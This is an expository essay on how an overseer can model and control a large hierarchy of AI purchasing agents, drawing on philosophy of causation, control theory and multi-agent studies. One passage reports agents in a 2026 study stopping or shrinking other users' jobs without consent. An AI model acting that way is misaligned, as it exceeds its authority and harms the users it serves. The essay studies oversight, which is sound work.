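In that experiment, the overseer would record only two things about each team: whether one of its agents was in charge of preventing duplicates, and how many duplicates the team had. She would ignore nearly everything else, such as what each agent bought and why it preferred one supplier to another. She has little choice, since nobody can keep a causal model of 1,111 agents in their head. But when her dashboard left out how hard the tasks were, she concluded that checks did no good, so she needs a way to tell which details she can leave out.

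### When further detail makes no difference

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls the condition she needs *conditional irrelevance*. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets. The exact shade of a target matters, because changing it from scarlet to cyan would stop the pecking. But once we know the target is red, it no longer matters whether it is scarlet or maroon.

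More generally, suppose a macro variable summarises many detailed ones, and intervening on the macro variable or on the details can change some effect. The details are conditionally irrelevant if, once an intervention has fixed the macro variable, changing them further makes no difference to the effect. This has to be true of every arrangement of the details that fits the macro variable's value, so finding two arrangements with the same effect isn't enough.

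Gases come close to meeting this condition. Given a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, the positions of its molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. Woodward quotes two physicists, Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who consider this lucky. Otherwise, they say, an engineer modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks, a situation they call "model chaos".

Whether an overseer can leave out a detail depends on which effect the overseer wants to predict. If every duplicate order costs the same to send back, the total cost depends on how many duplicates there are, whichever agents placed them. But the overseer can't tell from that number which warehouse is about to run out of shelf space.

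Woodward doesn't expect many summaries to meet the condition perfectly. The details they leave out may matter in rare cases, or only outside a certain range. In the purchasing case, small differences between the agents' deadlines didn't affect duplicate orders as long as every deadline left time to check the order book. An overseer could safely ignore those differences for months, until one deadline became too short.

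Some philosophers object that a complete low-level theory would answer every what-if question that a coarse one answers, and more. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show what depends on what, not just imply it. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, yet said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. An overseer with complete logs is in a similar position. The logs may contain the cause of the duplicates, but she can't explain them until she finds it. Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation is no worse when the details it omits are irrelevant. Being short of time doesn't make them irrelevant, because their relevance depends on the system.

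### Raising an average to 80%

Suppose that 100 agents each make one error a day. Half of them handle payments, where an error that nobody catches costs 10. The other half write drafts, where it costs 1. Reviewers now catch 60% of the errors in each group, so 20 payment errors and 20 draft errors get through, at a cost of 220. The overseer tells the reviewers to raise the average to 80%. They could do this in several ways:

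| Payment errors caught | Draft errors caught | Average | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 110 |
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 200 |

If the reviewers catch a share *p* of the payment errors, an average of 80% means that they catch a share 1.6 − *p* of the draft errors. The errors they miss then cost 500(1 − *p*) + 50(*p* − 0.6), or 470 − 450*p*. The details still matter because this cost depends on *p*, which the average doesn't determine. If all errors cost the same, the average would be enough, because the total cost of 20 missed errors wouldn't depend on how they were split between payments and drafts.

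The average can even rise while the cost goes up. If the reviewers move some of their time from payments to drafts, they might catch every draft error but only half of the payment errors. The average then rises from 60% to 75%, and the cost rises from 220 to 250. A reviewer under pressure to raise the average would probably do this if drafts are quicker to check.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention of this kind *ambiguous*. In their invented example, total cholesterol consists of two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person has medium total cholesterol if one kind is high and the other low. The risk of heart disease is 10% if a treatment produces this medium level with high HDL, but 80% if it does so with high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" therefore has no single effect on the risk.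 Doctors predicting the effect can give the whole range, weight the possibilities by how likely they are, or admit that they can't tell.

A randomised trial would give a single figure that depended on how the particular drug changed the two kinds of cholesterol, but the results would not show this dependence. The overseer's lottery has the same weakness. If she orders randomly chosen groups to reach 80%, she will learn what the order did this time, but next month's reviewers may reach 80% in another way. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that the usual statistical corrections for hidden common causes don't help either, because the fault lies in the choice of variable.

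Dong proposes replacing the aggregate with its parts when their effects differ too much. The overseer would then set two targets, one for payments and one for drafts. If she instead kept a single number by weighting each error by its cost, she could use it to measure how well the reviewers were doing but not to decide what to change. The remaining cost is 550 minus the cost of the errors that the reviewers catch, so the weighted number would restate the effect rather than identify a cause.

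Even the two targets may group different errors together, since a payment error can be a misplaced decimal point or a misspelt street. Dong doesn't recommend splitting variables as finely as possible, because coarse ones are easier to measure and apply to more cases. The overseer can stop splitting them when finer variables wouldn't change what she does. In another version of the cholesterol example, both ways of reaching "medium" carry the same 30% risk of heart disease, so a doctor needs only total cholesterol to predict that risk. Total cholesterol still isn't enough to predict a second disease that only HDL causes.

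### Intervening before or after summarising

Computer scientists have a precise test, called *causal abstraction*, for whether a coarse model is good enough. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out one version in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). Its central requirement is that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the summary.

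In the overseer's example, 40 missed errors initially cost 220, so she adopts a coarse model in which each missed error costs 5.5. If she summarises first, she can change only the average. She sets it to 80%, which leaves 20 missed errors, and the model predicts a cost of 110. If she intervenes first, she changes what the reviewers do, lets the day run, and adds up the cost, which may be 20, 110 or 200. Her coarse model fails the test because the two routes can give different costs.

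The simple model passes if the only changes allowed raise both rates equally. Beckers and Halpern build this restriction into their definition by specifying which interventions the models have to handle. A coarse model should therefore come with a list of the changes for which it is accurate. The overseer can also fix the problem by requiring the reviewers to keep the two rates equal. This makes her simple model accurate, though the company will pay 110 when it could have paid 20.

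Atticus Geiger and colleagues use the same requirement to test claims about neural networks. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before it adds the third. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. Then she repeats the first run, but takes the part of the network's internal state that she thinks holds the sum of the first two numbers and replaces it with the same part from the second run. If she is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and answer 12. Each swap that comes out as she predicted strengthens the evidence that the simple description fits.

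An overseer might believe that a second-level agent's plan affects duplicates only through its deadline. If she could rerun a day's work, she could test this by rerunning Monday with Tuesday's plan and checking whether Monday's duplicates change as much as she would expect from Tuesday's deadline alone. If they don't, something else in the plan matters, and she has to add it to her model.

### Who chooses the variables

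These tests apply to a summary that someone has already proposed. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionists give too little guidance on which summaries to propose, because they accept as a variable anything that can take two different values.

Woodward suggested choosing causes that are *proportional* to their effects, with just enough detail to account for them. For a pigeon that pecks at any red target, this was meant to favour "the target was red" over "the target was scarlet" as the cause of a peck. Franklin-Hall objects that a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan also fits the effect perfectly, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, although the variable is too narrow.

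If an interventionist requires a variable to cover every way the effect might come about, the variable becomes too broad. Suppose the pigeon would also peck when somebody fed it, tickled it or stimulated its brain. The best explanation of its pecking would then be that it saw red or was fed or was tickled or had its brain stimulated. Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the explanation to hold under many background conditions doesn't help, because someone can write those conditions into the variable too.

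An equally broad explanation of the bad week would be that the agents were short of time, the order book was offline, or a supplier confirmed every order twice. This explanation is true and covers a great deal, but an overseer couldn't use it.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, explains why. Moving from "scarlet rather than cyan" to "red" loses no information about what would have stopped the pecking, and adds some. But moving from "red" to the long list loses the information that changing the colour *alone* would have been enough. Given only the list, the pigeon might have been pecking because of a tickle. In the purchasing case, the list likewise leaves out that a longer deadline alone would have prevented the extra duplicates.

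Woodward replies that things that can change independently should be separate variables. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to a tickle, and a model that combines red and tickles into one variable can't represent this. He also drops the demand for a perfect one-to-one match with the effect, and prefers whichever available explanation shows more of what the effect depends on.

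These replies deal well with variables that are too broad and can rank any proposed candidates, but they don't provide the candidates. Franklin-Hall mentions another proposal, by John Campbell, to prefer *control variables*, which are variables that people can already manipulate. This suits an overseer, who knows roughly which effects she cares about and which changes she can make. But the average catch rate was a bad variable, even though she can order an increase in it whenever she likes. She found out only because she knew that some errors cost ten times as much as others, which she could not have learned from any general theory of causation.

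### Why hierarchies are often easier to understand

Herbert Simon thought that many complex systems are already divided into parts that people can study separately. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out.

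Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. Over a short period, each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Over a longer period, the others affect it only in aggregate, so someone predicting how one room will warm the next needs the first room's average temperature and can ignore its cubicles. This is another case of conditional irrelevance, and Simon's account gives a reason to expect it in nearly decomposable systems.

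If an agent hierarchy were like this, an overseer could look for faults that develop within hours by studying one team at a time. For slower faults, she could represent each branch by a few totals. Simon suspected that complex systems without such a structure might be largely beyond our understanding. If he is right, the systems we already understand are a biased sample and a poor guide to how manageable the next one will be.

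Simon used "hierarchy" to mean a pattern of strong and weak interactions, which may differ greatly from a chain of command. The purchasing agents have a perfect chain of command. But suppose that when an agent at the bottom places a duplicate order, each of the other 999 is equally likely to have bought the item first. The earlier buyer is then on the same team in 0.9% of cases. In 90%, it is in a different second-level branch, and an overseer who studied one branch at a time would miss the earlier order. For duplicates, the system is therefore about as far from nearly decomposable as it could be.

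The company could change this by having one branch buy all the gloves, another all the toner, and so on. Nearly all duplicates would then involve two agents in the same branch, and the overseer could look for their causes there. The division would have drawbacks, for instance when one branch had too much work and another had none. But the overseer would find the hierarchy easier to understand without learning anything new about any agent.

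### Shared parts and no slack

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems that are hard to oversee this way. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately see, often because several parts depend on the same component. It is *tightly coupled* if it has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow thought that a university was complex but loosely coupled, and that a dam was tightly coupled but fairly simple. He thought a nuclear plant was both complex and tightly coupled, and he called serious accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they would eventually happen however careful people were.

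The order book makes the purchasing system interactively complex because it connects agents that never exchange messages. The shorter deadline tightened the coupling by removing the time for checks.

Perrow's distinction suggests a remedy that requires less understanding. The company could hold every order for an hour and compare it with the order book before sending it. The overseer might still not know why duplicates were rising, but most duplicates would never reach a supplier. That slack would also give her time to learn what she left out of her model.

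Perrow also saw a dilemma about authority. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can use their judgement, while tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for local experiments. An organisation that needs both can't easily combine them. The second-level agent that changed its deadline was using its judgement, but it couldn't see the other nine branches.

Critics have complained that Perrow gave no way to measure either property, and that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, have run dangerous, complicated systems for years with few accidents. His claim that accidents are inevitable is therefore hard to test. An overseer can still use his distinction by looking first wherever many agents share something and nothing slows them down.

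### Groups that do worse than their members

Agents that share something can fail as a group even when each could do its own task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving several users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Unlike the teams in *Aligning AI Teams*, these agents had no common goal. They shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for changes to a program. The researchers chose requests that one agent could handle, so that any difference would come from coordination.

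In the first setting, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent that ran jobs overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64% and teams whose members could message one another scored 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%.

Many of the agents never acted. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, though the larger teams also had different jobs. Someone who read the log of one idle agent could easily think the agent was waiting its turn. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the scores at every team size, and a lead told to put valuable jobs first beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight.

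An overseer who inspected only single agents could even misjudge which runs had gone well. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. A reader of the logs would rightly object, but runs with this interference usually scored higher on total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Total value doesn't count how users feel when someone else's agent kills their job, so an overseer needs to look at both the individual agents and the group.

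The clinic results are weaker evidence that group failures can't be seen by looking at single agents. Each caller's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar, which meant moving a routine one. Opus 5's teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases and its coordinator in 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent stricter instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, and the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. Many agents had been booking urgent patients for a later day, which an overseer could have seen by reading one log.

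*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a clearer case. In it, 24 groups of nine agents sent requests to either A or B. To complete all eight of its jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine members of a group in one condition and different for each member in another. Across all 24 groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which prompts were grouped together.

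With the model Sol, A received almost the same number of requests in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216. But when the members of a group had the same number, they reacted alike. Seventeen groups sent everything to A and completed six of the eight jobs each, while the other seven sent at most two requests there and completed between two and four. When the numbers differed within groups, nine groups completed all eight. An overseer who inspected the prompts one by one or looked only at the total would have found no difference between the conditions. To see it, she had to know how the requests were spread across the groups.

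A message that sounds helpful can also make similar agents crowd together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a tip about which of two roads to take. When they added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, nearly all of the agents took the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road.

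In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents took 80 minutes on average and the people 44. The overall average of 71 minutes describes neither group. Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations of agents and treating messages to them as interventions. An overseer who sends all 1,111 agents a reminder about duplicates should expect them to react together.

### Leaving out the inside of the network

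The neural networks that agents run on add another layer of detail. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning a model's internal activity into readable text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

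This is a judgement about what researchers can achieve soon. It doesn't show that overseers can do without a full account, which could be necessary even if researchers can't yet produce it. By Woodward's standard, the rest of the network would be irrelevant only if, given what the monitors can read, it made no further difference to the behaviour that matters. The decision doesn't show that, and the team's own caution suggests that nobody should assume it. The decision also doesn't show that an overseer needs the full account. She can restore a deadline and predict fairly well what will happen without knowing anything about the network's internal values.

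The kind of evidence behind a partial account also matters. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three questions about a model that refuses harmful requests: whether some internal activity accompanies refusals, whether changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, and whether a particular change would have produced a refusal in one case where the model complied. Evidence that answers one of these doesn't settle the next. For instance, a written description of an internal feature may predict when the feature is active without showing that the feature influences what the model does. Such descriptions can even score well on random structure. Like the slope from her dashboard, a tool that only picks up correlations could help the overseer notice trouble but not choose a correction.

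The overseer can't easily leave out whether all 1,000 agents at the bottom run on the same model, because if they do, their mistakes may not be independent. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of dropping the order-book check on a given day. If the agents fail independently, about ten will drop it each day, and hardly ever more than 20. If one trigger affects every agent, all 1,000 will drop it on about one day in 100, and none will on the other days. The long-run average is ten a day in both cases, so an overseer who knows only the average can't tell which kind of system she has.

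## Whether control requires a model of the system

If the company's software refused every order that was already in the order book, duplicates would stop whether or not the agents' lapses were independent, so the overseer would no longer need to know which was the case. Control often works without such knowledge. People drive for decades without knowing how an engine works, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without any understanding. Perhaps an overseer could steer her agents well while understanding very little about them. Mathematicians and psychologists have studied this question, and their answers depend heavily on what they count as good control.

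### Eight responses to 1,024 kinds of trouble

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a limit on every controller. He called it the law of requisite variety, where "variety" is the number of different things that can happen.

Suppose that 1,024 kinds of trouble can arise in the purchasing system and that the overseer has eight responses, such as restoring a deadline or halting a branch. Suppose also that using the same response for two different kinds of trouble always leads to two different outcomes. However she assigns the responses, she has to use at least one of them for 128 or more kinds of trouble (1,024 ÷ 8), so there will be at least 128 possible outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, she would need 1,024 responses, one for each kind of trouble.

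These assumptions don't always hold. If she halts the whole hierarchy, the outcome is the same whatever the trouble was, because nobody buys anything. The calculation also allows her only one response. Four responses in a row would give her 8⁴ = 4,096 options if every sequence had its own effect. Finally, the calculation counts outcomes as different even when the difference doesn't matter to her.

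The law concerns how many responses the overseer has, and doesn't show that she needs to understand the system. A clerk with 1,024 responses and a list of which to use for each kind of trouble would do as well as an expert. But somebody has to write the list, and an overseer who matched her eight responses badly to the trouble could end up with far more than 128 outcomes.

### The good regulator theorem

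In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that controlling a system well requires modelling it. Their proof involves the state of the system, the regulator's response, and an outcome that depends on both. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the bird's flight is part of the system, what happens in the hunter's brain is part of the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

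They measure success by *entropy*, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and higher the more evenly the outcomes are spread. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

An optimal regulator always produces the same outcome in the same state of the system. If it sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in one state, it could lower the entropy by producing the more common of the two more often, so it would not be optimal. If A and B were the only outcomes, moving from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split would lower the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator might still vary its response when several responses lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit, and the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response in the same state. It therefore follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator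 with such a rule a model of the system.

The theorem shows roughly that the best regulator never needs to act at random, which is much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators are not models, although those are needlessly complex. The bigger problem is that they require so little of a model that a regulator giving the same response in every state can qualify. An overseer who never intervened could therefore count as a model of her agents. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the true state of the system, whereas the overseer sees 0.036% of the decisions and has to infer the rest. Finally, low entropy is not the same as success, since a purchasing system that never bought anything would have an entropy of zero.

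### When an overseer has to keep a model

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth had already found the proof inadequate. In 2021, Wentworth proposed a repair that gives conditions under which a regulator must keep a model.

In the purchasing case, suppose the overseer reads the logs each morning, takes notes, and can't go back to the logs. In the afternoon she has to make a decision, but she doesn't know beforehand which one. Suppose also that her decisions are always the best anyone could make from those logs, and that her notes contain only what she needs.

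If the only decision is whether to halt the toner branch, her notes may need to contain only a single "no". But suppose Monday's logs make it 30% likely that the order book is out of date, and Tuesday's make it 60% likely. She may have to decide whether to rebuild the order book, which is worth doing only if the chance is above 50%. Her notes for the two days then have to differ. Wentworth assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough for this to happen with *any* two sets of logs that point to different probabilities. Her notes must then preserve every such difference, and they preserve no others because they contain nothing unnecessary. So they amount to the probability of each possible state of the system, given the logs, and it's reasonable to call that a model.

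This argument depends on the overseer having to make a variety of decisions, because an overseer with one narrow task can discard most of the information. But the model the argument requires describes the system's present state, and an overseer could know that the order book is probably out of date without knowing why.

Virgo and colleagues assume less than Wentworth and conclude less. They call a regulator good if, given a suitable start, it can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable states forever. For example, a thermostat might have to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It turns the heating on below 22 degrees and off otherwise, and the temperature changes by one degree a minute. An observer can treat the thermostat as if it believed that the room was between 19 and 21 degrees whenever the heating was on, and between 22 and 25 whenever it was off. These "beliefs"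 change with each new reading in a way that would make sense for someone who knew how the room warms and cools. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way.

The interpretation can be trivial, though. A doorstop holds a door open and has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with the evidence as she rules out suspects. Conant and Ashby thought designers should always start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because of cases like the doorstop.

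A rule that no order may exceed 100 dollars requires almost no model of the system. It limits the damage from any single order whatever the agents are doing, and the person who enforces it does not need to know what they are doing.

### Doing well after many changes

A device as simple as a doorstop can fail when its surroundings change, for example if someone rehangs the door to open the other way. Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a decision-maker needs a causal model to keep doing well through such changes.

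Richens and Everitt consider an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) that observes something, makes a decision, and gets a pay-off that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Somebody then intervenes on the world, for instance by fixing one variable at a new value. The agent learns what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Its *regret* is how far its average pay-off falls short of the average pay-off of the best possible decisions. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret after any of a large class of interventions, an onlooker can work out from the agent's decisions alone the causal model of everything that affects the pay-off.

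For example, suppose the overseer has to hold or release a batch of orders. Holding it incurs a loss of 1. Releasing it incurs a loss of 5 if it contains a duplicate and no loss otherwise, so she should hold it if the chance of a duplicate is above 20%. An onlooker wants to learn from her decisions how deadlines affect duplicates. He tells her that somebody has either given the agents a short deadline, with probability *p*, or removed any duplicates from the batch. He raises *p* from zero and finds that she switches from releasing to holding at 50%. The overall chance of a duplicate must then be 20%, so the chance with a short deadline must be 40%.

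With a long deadline this doesn't work, because she always releases the batch. So he tells her instead that the agents had a long deadline with probability *p*, and that otherwise somebody planted a duplicate. She switches from holding to releasing when *p* reaches 8/9. At that point the overall chance of a duplicate is again 20%. Planted duplicates occur in 1/9 of cases and so contribute about 11.1 percentage points. The other 8.9 points come from the 8/9 of cases with a long deadline, so the chance of a duplicate in those cases must be 10%. The onlooker has learned, without looking at any orders, that shortening the deadline raises the chance of a duplicate from 10% to 40%.

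The general proof uses such switching points to recover every causal link that leads to the pay-off, including links between variables that the agent never sees. It works for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones, in which a variable has effects that do not change the average pay-off.

Overseers can't be expected to decide perfectly, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version of their result for agents with some regret. If the overseer's decisions may be up to 0.1 worse than the best ones, she could switch anywhere between 45% and 55% in the first test. The onlooker could then conclude only that a short deadline gives a 36% to 44% chance of a duplicate. When regret is small, the recovered model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. Conversely, an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find decisions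 with little regret.

Richens and Everitt describe this as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem, and conclude that robust control requires understanding, meaning a learned causal model. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases affect their symptoms.

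An overseer seems to be in much the same position, but applying the theorem to her is an inference, and it needs several things to be true:

- She decides nearly as well as possible after almost any change, including changes she has never met. Her employer can only see how she did after the changes that happened.
- Her decision doesn't alter what she is deciding about. This is true when she holds a batch, but false when she restores a deadline, which is the more important part of her job. Richens and Everitt think the assumption mainly simplifies the proof, and expect that others can remove it.
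- The best decision depends on what has changed. If it were always right to halt the branch, she would need no model.
- She makes the decisions herself. If she follows the advice of an engineer or another AI system, the causal model may be there and not in her head.

Where these conditions hold, an overseer without a causal model will decide badly after *some* change. The theorem gives no estimate of when that change will come. In a warehouse where nothing has changed for ten years, it might not come during her career. She has less time if her agents can rewrite one another's deadlines.

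The theorem also doesn't guarantee understanding as most philosophers describe it. An onlooker can extract the causal model from the overseer's decisions, but the overseer may not be able to put it into words.

### The sugar factory

Psychologists have studied people who seem to be in that position. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, reported three experiments in which people learned to control simple simulated systems and then answered written questions about them. The best known of these systems is a sugar factory. In each round, the player chooses how many workers to employ and then sees how much sugar the factory has produced. The player doesn't know the equation behind it:

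P = 2W − P′ + e

P is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the number of workers in hundreds, and P′ is the previous output. W and P both range from 1 to 12, and e is a random error of −1, 0 or +1. The usual target is 9,000 tons, and the experimenters count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 as a hit.

The minus sign makes the factory hard to work out, because the effect of employing a given number of workers depends on the previous output. Without the random error, if the last output was 6,000 tons and the player employs 900 workers, the factory produces 12,000 tons. If she keeps the workforce at 900, output falls back to 6,000, then rises to 12,000, and keeps alternating.

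Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. People who controlled the factory well tended to give worse answers than people who controlled it badly, and some psychologists took this as evidence of two competing ways of learning, one conscious and one unconscious.

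Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, so there are 144 combinations. A player who stays close to the target sees only a few of them, while a bad player may see many more. The questions covered the full range of combinations, so the bad player had seen more of the answers.

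Buchner and colleagues tested this with 38 students at the University of Bonn, who played two blocks of 30 rounds. The students hit the target an average of 7.6 times in the first block and 9.1 times in the second, an improvement that could be due to chance. They then predicted the factory's next output in 12 cases and got about five right, counting predictions one step off as correct. As the researchers had expected, students who hit the target more often had met fewer combinations, and students who had met more combinations made better predictions, but this pattern held only under certain conditions. The researchers also expected that anyone who worked out the equation would do well at both hitting the target and predicting the output.

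Their explanation is uncomfortable for anyone who employs overseers, because it implies that doing the job well can contribute to an overseer's ignorance of how her agents fail. If she keeps them running smoothly for a year, she sees very little of how they behave when things go wrong.

Dienes and Fahey found in 1995 that, instead of the equation, people learn something like a look-up table of particular situations and the responses that worked in them before. In a later experiment, reported in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, they found that people did better in situations they had met before, whether or not they recognised them. Such a table should be of little use in a new situation, and Marescaux found some evidence for this. Participants who had practised with a target of 9,000 tons did worse on written questions about reaching 6,000 tons than on those about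 reaching 9,000.

But the skill may transfer better than this suggests. In an experiment reported in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning* (Fum and Stocco, 2003), some players changed targets halfway through. Those who moved from 9,000 tons to 3,000 then scored 12.84 hits on average, nearly as many as players who had aimed for 3,000 all along (13.18) and more than beginners at that target (10.57). Remembered cases can't easily explain this, because hardly any from the old target would have been useful for the new one. Fum and Stocco think that players learn which simple strategies tend to pay off, such as repeating whatever has just worked. On this account, Marescaux's result needn't mean that learning fails to transfer, because some targets are easier to hit than others.

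These experiments don't contradict Richens and Everitt, whose theorem is about changes in how a system works. Changing the target left the factory's equation the same, so the experiments didn't test that kind of change. The students in Bonn also managed only nine hits in 30 rounds, while a player who knew the equation would average about 25. The sugar factory therefore shows that people can improve at control without being able to explain what they are doing, but not that they can become very good at it or stay good after the factory changes.

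Fum and Stocco also describe a 1991 study in which Berry had people watch someone else run the factory before trying it themselves. The participants did no better than beginners, even after watching twice. If the same is true of agents, an overseer won't learn to steer them by reading their decisions and will need to practise, preferably on a simulated hierarchy where her mistakes do no harm.

### Rules set before the agents act

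The overseer could also do most of her steering before the agents start. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers of agents have to work this way at least in part. There is little point in having an agent if a person approves every action, and by the time a pattern shows up in the totals, the harm has already happened.

Their example is an AI secretary that works for a professor who heads a research group. It declines meetings for good reasons, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students. The professor cares about supervising them and would never have agreed to this pattern, though she would have found nothing wrong with any single refusal.

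Baum and colleagues propose that she write a *normative agenda* covering four things before the agents act. For the purchasing agents, the *purposes* might be to keep every department supplied at a fair price. An *authorisation boundary* could forbid any agent to shorten another's deadline by more than ten minutes. The *considerations* are reasons to weigh when no rule settles the matter, such as that saving an hour is rarely worth buying something twice. An *escalation trigger* could hand control back to the overseer if duplicates exceed 1,300 in a day. The company normally has about 1,111 a day, so if duplicates doubled, they would set off the trigger on the first day.

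The work then repeats in three phases. The overseer specifies the agenda, the agents act under it, and the overseer inspects what they did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues insist on reasons as well as rules because no list of rules can cover every case, and because people often discover what they care about only when an agent has ignored it.

They distinguish four ways in which this can fail:

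| Failure | In the purchasing case | Whose fault |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention deadlines | The overseer's |
| Translation | The agenda puts the order-book check first, but it reaches the agents as one tip among many | The provider's |
| Compliance | The agents get the rule and skip the check anyway when time is short | The provider's |
| Inspection | The records show skipped checks, but nobody compares them with the agenda | The overseer's, or the provider's if the records are unreadable |

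Baum and colleagues hold that the overseer owes an explanation for any harm it was her job to guard against, whoever is at fault. She owes it even if she did everything right, though she then deserves no blame.

Anticipatory oversight reduces how much the overseer has to know while the agents are running. To respond to the trigger, she only has to know that duplicates have passed 1,300. Deciding what to do next is harder, because halting a branch and restoring a deadline have different effects.

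Inspection requires her to understand why something happened. All four failures produce the same doubled count on her dashboard but need different repairs. For example, if she rewrites an agenda that the agents were ignoring, they will probably ignore the new one too.

She needs the most understanding for specification. Nobody would think to limit changes to deadlines without some idea of how deadlines affect checks. Even then, an agent that can't shorten a deadline might give its subordinates twice as much work, which would have the same effect. To write a good boundary, she has to predict what the agents will do once it is in place, which is a what-if question about a system that doesn't exist yet. Some boundaries, such as the limit of 100 dollars per order, need much less insight. The company could rely on limits like that for a while, but they only reduce the cost of mistakes. Trial runs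 in a simulation, which Baum and colleagues also suggest, would let her test some effects instead of having to predict them.

Baum and colleagues admit that a company could write agendas and hold inspections purely for show. They also leave out systems in which agents interact with one another, so their account doesn't cover most of what went wrong in the bad week. In the purchasing hierarchy, an agenda written for the top agent has to pass through three more levels, and agents could mistranslate it at each one.

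### What managers do

Anyone who has worked in a large organisation may find this overcautious. The head of a hospital oversees surgeons without being able to do their job, and directors run companies without knowing how the payroll software works. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, argues that delegating to an AI agent is an ordinary management decision, neither wise nor reckless in itself. Managers delegate because they lack time or expertise, and a good subordinate often knows more about the task than they do. They have to define the result they want, give the subordinate enough authority, set limits, check progress and agree on what happens if things go wrong, and they remain accountable throughout. This is close to anticipatory oversight, and it works well enough that most organisations depend on it.

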